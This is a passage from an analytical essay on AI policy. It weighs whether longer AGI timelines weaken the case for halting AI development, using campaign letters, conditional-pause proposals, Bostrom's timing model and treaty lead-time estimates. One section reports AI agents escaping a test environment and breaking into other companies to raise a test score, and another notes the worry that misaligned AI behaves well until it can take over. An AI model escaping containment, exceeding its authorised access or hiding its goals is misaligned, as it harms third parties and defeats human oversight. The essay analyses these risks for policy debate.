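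| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Slower progress at the frontier | An extra year or two gained | Slightly earlier again |

The request with the most demanding exit condition came while forecasts were lengthening, and two milder requests came after forecasts had shortened, but different people made them. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned against the race to build AGI for years, and most of its signatories would have lost nothing from a ban. The employees who signed in July were asking governments for the power to restrain their own employers. Even a request for tools was a considerable step for them, and it is similar to MIRI's proposal for an off switch.

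The forecasters also moved towards slowing AI. The AI Futures Project's list of publications includes *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, described as "the least bad plan we currently know of", and a set of proposals from August for pacing AI development in the United States. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. His median forecast for AGI was still for a later date than when he published *AI 2027*, or for about the same date.

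### What else happened in the summer of 2026

On 21 July, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

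That is evidence of a cause other than timelines. Altman was reacting to something his company's systems had done, and someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have reacted the same way. But the incident can't explain everything. Collecting more than 1,200 signatures in a week would have been very quick, so the organisers had probably begun before the news came out.

The employees gave a different reason in the letter itself. They wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. In June, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The estimated coding uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys also rose, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

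Those surveys also went into the AI Futures Project's August forecast, so the same reports were both shortening timelines and alarming employees. There is no good way to tell whether an engineer signed because AGI now seemed two years closer or because AI had taken over much of the engineer's own work that spring. An engineer who watched that happen may hardly separate the two beliefs. The published forecasts are a little easier to rule out as the trigger for September's essay, because they had moved only slightly since April.

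### Why carrying on proves so little

Advocates of a halt did not withdraw their requests when forecasts lengthened. Elmore had said in advance that they shouldn't. MIRI put most of its effort in 2025 into a book that deliberately gives no date. This fits the view that their case rests mainly on concerns other than timelines, such as the difficulty of alignment or the lack of public consent.

It fits less flattering explanations equally well. A campaigner with staff, donors and a public reputation has reasons to keep going that have nothing to do with evidence. Some people may not change their minds about anything. An outside observer would see the same behavior from them as from someone whose argument still holds if the date is later.

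The change may also have been too small to matter to either of them. If alignment needs decades of work, learning that AGI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2027 is no reason to relax. The later date was also still much earlier than most AI researchers had predicted in 2022. A forecast that moved by twenty or thirty years and convinced the advocates would be a better test, but that has not happened.

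Bad conduct by advocates would not make their conclusion false. If every advocate had gone quiet in November 2025, superintelligence would have been just as dangerous, because the danger depends on how AI systems behave and how soon anyone can control them. How people respond to a changed forecast is evidence about their motives and habits, which can help an outsider decide whom to trust. Kokotajlo does fairly well by that standard, since he wrote down his dates and revised them in both directions. The 2028 stop-loss is one of the few attempts to name in advance a result that should make worried people reconsider, but its author was already sceptical of the strategy, and the people it was meant for mostly rejected the date.

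## Would longer timelines weaken the case for a halt?

Longer timelines would weaken the case for stopping AI development today much more than the case for preparing to stop it. People who argue about this often conflate three questions: whether the world needs a halt because dangerous AI would otherwise arrive before anyone can align it, whether the halt has to start now, and whether governments could establish and maintain one.

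Whether a halt is needed, whether it is urgent and whether it is feasible are separate questions. In 2023 Hinton thought that stopping might be quite sensible but that nobody would do it, so his doubt was about feasibility. Someone certain that AGI was 30 years away could expect the world to need a halt in the 2050s and still see no urgency. A longer timeline can also make a halt less necessary but more feasible, because researchers have more time to find ways to avoid one and diplomats have more time to arrange one.

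Longer timelines would reduce the need for a halt, but how much depends on how hard alignment is. In the race between two dates described earlier, a later arrival of AI helped a good deal if alignment needed decades of work, but little if it needed centuries.

A high risk doesn't by itself show that a pause is needed. An alignment researcher who took part in the 2023 online debate about pausing AI wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change his opinion of a pause. His opinion depended on whether people would do better with a pause than without one. If they would spend the pause arguing and learn nothing, even a very high risk would be a poor reason for it.

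### Waiting until a model looks dangerous

The same researcher favoured a conditional pause, which begins only when a model fails a safety test. In his example, the pause would begin if a model could, with 80% reliability, do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own.

He argued that a later pause would be better, partly because safety researchers would have more capable models to study and everyone would have had some practice dealing with misuse. He also expected the will to stop to grow with the evidence, so a later pause might last longer. Governments could also pass such a rule more easily, because it wouldn't require anyone to give up what they were already doing.

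He conceded that the blanket ban has some advantages. Campaigners can explain it in about five words, which he thought was all they would get. Developers would find it harder to game. It is also less likely to come too late than a threshold-based policy, though he thought regulators could make that policy's risk tiny by setting the threshold low.

Longer timelines strengthen the case for testing models over a blanket ban, because a ban gives up more benefits the longer it lasts, while a test restricts very little until a model fails it. Regulators would also have years to find out what their tests miss, whereas if AGI were three years away, they might find out too late.

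The plan still depends on getting a warning in time. MIRI expects a capable system with bad goals to behave well until it no longer has to, and longer timelines don't change that.

A 2026 forum post argued against the broader view that the world should pause at some point, but not yet. It said that stopping a whole industry takes time, so development would continue into danger while governments worked out how to stop it. It also argued that a first pause would make a second one easier, because a main obstacle is the belief that stopping is impossible.

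One reader doubted this because of Covid. The reader suspected that many people now thought worse of the strict measures governments had imposed, and that opponents of such measures had had time to organise. Another reader replied that pausing AI research would disturb ordinary life far less than a lockdown did. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shares the first reader's worry. The first item on his list of ways a pause could backfire is that it comes too early, so people decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would have helped. This is more likely if timelines are long, because the public would have to put up with the restrictions for many years before anything dangerous was close.

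### What builds up during a halt

If a ban covered only large training runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving, which would create the kind of overhang that people already worried about before 2023. The first model trained after the ban might be several generations ahead of the last one trained before it, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the generations in between.

The researcher who favoured conditional pauses assumed that the resources needed to build a catastrophic system fall about threefold (half an order of magnitude) each year. If that decline comes entirely from better algorithms and continues through a six-year ban, the same machines would do a thousand times as much by the end. He thought the objection was weaker against a conditional pause, because he expected AI progress to be slower by the time one began.

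If timelines are long, an early pause does less good, but it is also less likely to end in a dangerous leap. A thousandfold jump could go straight past human level if AGI is five years away, but would probably land well short of it if AGI is thirty years away.

MIRI's answer is a draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. This would slow the build-up of an overhang but give inspectors much more to police. Barnett and Scher also allow for a halt that ends in stages, which would let developers use the stored-up progress gradually. Other supporters of a pause think the objection matters little, because they expect progress to speed up by far more than any overhang could account for once AI systems can do AI research without people.

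### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to save most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his paper, he considers when to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive.

In his simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of disaster. This is true for any *x* below 97%.

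He then allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The chance of disaster is *p*₀ today, and safety work shrinks it at a rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person alive today can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

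t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait until the chance of disaster has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) and then go ahead. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. Someone who starts from a risk of 50% should wait 9.4 years, and someone who starts from 80% should wait 13.8. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

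Readers mostly noticed how much risk is acceptable under this model. But a wait of nine or fourteen years is also far longer than the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

A more elaborate version brings in timelines. It separates the years before AGI exists from any deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely, and it gives less weight to distant years of life. Bostrom assumes that safety work will go fastest just after AGI appears, when researchers can finally study the real system. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best pauses, with ranges that depend on whether ordinary safety work cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year:

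| Years until AGI | Best pause if the risk today is 50% | Best pause if the risk today is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 to 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 1.3 years | 2.2 to 3.0 years |
| 10 | 1.0 to 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 to 11 months | 4 months to 1.3 years |

A longer timeline shortens the pause because researchers have more time to reduce the risk before AGI arrives. If they cut the remaining risk by 10% each year, a risk of 80% falls to about 10% after 20 years.

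The model gives a stronger result if people can also choose how fast to reach AGI. Suppose AGI would arrive in 20 years by default and the risk today is 80%. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then to reach AGI quickly, pause, and still launch it about 12 or 13 years before it would otherwise have existed.

His result relies heavily on a burst of safety progress after AGI appears. If MIRI is right that nobody can properly test a superintelligence without giving it a real chance to take over, there may be no such burst, and hurrying towards AGI would be a terrible mistake. The link between long timelines and short pauses also depends on safety work making steady progress before AGI arrives. If it made none, the risk on arrival would be the same whether AGI was 5 years away or 20.

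Medicine could improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks a breakthrough against ageing is more plausible if AGI takes several decades. Far fewer people would then die while waiting. If death rates had already fallen to 1 in 1,400 by the time AGI was available, and the risk was 80% with AGI available today, the best pause would rise from 6.3 years to between 9 and 18. One reader complained that Bostrom had never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, although he had quantified much else. The complaint is reasonable and matters most for the long timelines on which he recommends hurrying.

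In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though at 58 he is one of the people whose lives a delay would put at risk. Bostrom, however, writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who seems to be Bostrom added that he wouldn't call its exclusive focus on existing people the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

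Advocates of delay often count future people as well. There could be so many of them that even a tiny cut in extinction risk would outweigh many years of lost medical progress. On that view, the deaths Bostrom attributes to delay still matter, but they aren't enough to settle whether to halt.

Another forum essay argues that this case for delay isn't really utilitarian and relies on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, but AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of beings whose lives also had value. The certain loss would be the people alive at the time, and delay also hurts people alive today. The essay accepts that delay makes sense for people who think AI will probably kill them, but considers speeding up the more practical choice for those who put that risk below about 15%.

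Readers objected that the essay gave no evidence that an AI civilisation would be nearly as valuable as a human one, and said AIs would probably not care about the same things. The author answered that nobody knew either way, so people should suspend judgement. But that uncertainty is a fairly good utilitarian reason to wait. If the future could turn out wonderful or worthless depending on whether AIs have experiences, it would be worth finding out whether they do before letting them replace humans. A longer timeline would give people time to investigate this without a halt.

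### Arranging a halt takes years

One participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that "near future" means different things to engineers and to treaty negotiators. By his account, climate treaties take a decade or more just to convene, and arms control talks between two nuclear powers take years to start and another three or four to produce an agreement. He therefore proposed a pause starting two years later, and thought even that was behind schedule.

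MIRI thinks governments might need years to build an off switch, and its draft treaty depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. Officials can do much of the early work, such as registering chips, training inspectors and agreeing on who may order a stop, long before anyone builds dangerous AI. More time would make all of that easier, if governments used it. They may not, because ministers have more pressing problems than something expected in 2050. MIRI got a hearing in the first place because AGI suddenly seemed close.

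A later halt would also be harder to enforce. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips when it first becomes possible, and the requirement then falls threefold each year. The project would need about 1,200 chips after four years and about 15 after eight. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but they have little hope of finding 15. Barnett and Scher warn that more countries may be making chips by then. Companies also keep selling chips in the meantime, so officials will have more to trace if they start a register late.

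This supports building an off switch early more strongly than it supports using it early. A halt that begins now would have to remain effective for longer as the same requirements fall, unless it also stopped the research that lowers them.

### Adding the lead time to the race

The earlier model of a race between AI and alignment can include the time it takes to arrange a halt. As before, *a* is the average wait for dangerous AI and *s* the average wait for a solution, and each is equally likely to arrive in any year. Suppose a halt takes *L* years to arrange. It will do some good only if neither AI nor the solution has arrived by then, and if AI would otherwise have come first. The chance of that is

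[s/(a + s)] × e^(−L(1/a + 1/s))

The exponential part is the chance that neither AI nor alignment has arrived after *L* years. The fraction is the chance that AI then arrives first, which is the same as at the start because in this model neither gets closer with time. The table uses *s* = 30 and *L* = 8 only as an illustration. The last column shows how much the chance of a useful halt drops if governments begin arranging it five years later.

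| Average wait for AI | Alignment comes first anyway | AI comes first, before the halt is ready | The halt is ready and needed | Lost by starting five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 72% | 13% | 9 points |
| 10 years | 25% | 49% | 26% | 13 points |
| 20 years | 40% | 29% | 31% | 10 points |
| 40 years | 57% | 16% | 27% | 7 points |
| 80 years | 73% | 8% | 19% | 4 points |

Starting work on a halt now is most valuable when the timeline is neither short nor long. If AI comes very soon, the world badly needs a halt but probably can't arrange one in time. If AI is far off, there is plenty of time to arrange one, but researchers will probably have solved alignment by then. With these numbers, the peak is at exactly 20 years. In general, it is at *a* = (*L* + √(*L*² + 4*Ls*))/2, so the longer a halt takes to arrange, the longer the timeline at which starting now is most valuable.

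In the model, lengthening the wait for AI from 10 years to 40 raises the chance that preparations prove useful only from 26% to 27%, even though the need for a halt falls considerably. Urgency also falls, because a five-year delay reduces that chance by 7 points instead of 13. This gives some support to Elmore's claim that a good proposal shouldn't depend on the latest forecast, though she proposed a halt and the model supports only preparing for one.

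If alignment takes 300 years on average, the same change raises the chance from 42% to 70%. People who think alignment is extremely hard should therefore welcome a longer timeline as a better chance to organise a halt, and they have no reason to see it as an argument against one.

The model leaves out a lot, and some of it matters:

- It treats the arrival of AI as very unpredictable. Even with an average wait of 40 years, there is an 18% chance that AI comes within eight. If everyone knew that it would take exactly 40 years, governments could wait 32 of them before doing anything.
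- It fixes the lead time at eight years. A frightening accident might cut that to one, while a reassuring forecast might stretch it to twenty.
- It assumes that the halt works and lasts until somebody solves alignment. When the average wait for a solution is 30 years, there is an even chance that the halt would have to last more than 21.
- It counts no costs, neither the effort spent on a halt that nobody turns out to need nor the deaths in Bostrom's model.

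The model also doesn't determine when development should stop. Governments that had finished their preparations could wait for a failed safety test before halting development, so a supporter of conditional pauses could accept every number in the table.

### The halt that governments might actually pass

Longer timelines offer little reassurance if governments choose the wrong kind of halt. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Their press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause". The following week, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose such ideas.

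Leicht thinks AI development has so far gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. New techniques have appeared about as soon as computers could run them, so there is little overhang of unused computing power. Progress is limited by the need for huge data centres, which governments can see. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A halt could lose these advantages, because the industry would regroup somewhere, possibly under worse conditions, and Leicht does not want to take that risk.

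He also argues that American politics would produce a bad version of a pause. Support for a pause comes from the left and right flanks, and moderates gain by attacking it. A pause that passed would have to satisfy people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, who all have bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction and would want a win before the next election. Congress would therefore pass a domestic moratorium first and leave the treaty for later, while chips, money and talent moved abroad. He thinks that would be worse than no pause at all.

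In a published reply, a supporter of a pause objected that the point of pausing is to buy time to improve the situation, and that Leicht had treated it like drawing a new hand of cards. Leicht agreed that this was a fair criticism but doubted that the present industry would survive a pause. He thought investors would leave and determined developers would look for methods that inspectors couldn't see.

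The reply also predicted that America's national security officials would resist a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht called this "an incredibly specific prediction". His view is more convincing, because the officials would need both the power to block a popular law and the patience to wait for a treaty.

The reply is stronger on Leicht's own plan. He wants transparency rules first, then independent audits of AI companies, then narrow laws to fix whatever the audits find. If the audits found that a system was too dangerous to continue, somebody would need the power to stop it, and Leicht doesn't provide for that. MIRI's first request, an off switch, would provide that power, so it fits his plan better than either side's tone suggests.

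Leicht had also written that no moderates in Congress were ready to propose a milder version of the pause. But four months later, the AI companies' own employees proposed something similar when they called for the tools to slow development if necessary.

Timelines affect these proposals differently. Leicht expects his plan to take months to years, which leaves plenty of time if AGI is 20 years away but little if it is two. A unilateral moratorium gets worse as timelines lengthen, because other countries have more time to build what America has stopped building. If AGI is two years away, they might not catch up before a treaty is ready. Longer timelines make an international halt easier to negotiate, but Bostrom worries that a strictly enforced one could become a permanent ban, because AI could not advance in any country.

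He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimated that lead at only a few months, which is far too short for anyone who thinks alignment needs decades.

### Why did the forecast lengthen?

Forecasters can move a date from 2030 to 2050 for reasons that have opposite implications for a halt.

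Forecasters might expect longer timelines because they have found a technical obstacle, such as some kind of learning that present methods can't produce. That would be reassuring, but nobody could predict when someone would find a way past it. Companies would probably keep building data centres for ordinary products in the meantime, so the hardware to exploit the discovery would already be running, and AI could improve very suddenly. Limits on training would do little to delay such a discovery, and alignment work on today's models might not carry over to the new kind. The long forecast would make an immediate halt look unnecessary, but it would make an off switch more valuable, because there might be no time to build one after the discovery.

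Longer timelines would be much easier to manage if they came from a shortage of chips, electricity or money. Progress would be gradual, and governments could see new factories and power stations being built years before anyone used them to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would have large, obvious sites to visit. This scenario offers the strongest argument for waiting while keeping a conditional pause in reserve. Better algorithms would still reduce the number of chips a project needed, so the advantage wouldn't last forever.

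Forecasters might also have moved the date later because they expect government rules to slow AI down. In that case, repealing the rules would bring back the earlier date and whatever need there had been for a halt. Not all forecasters rule out this explanation as explicitly as the AI Futures Project now does.
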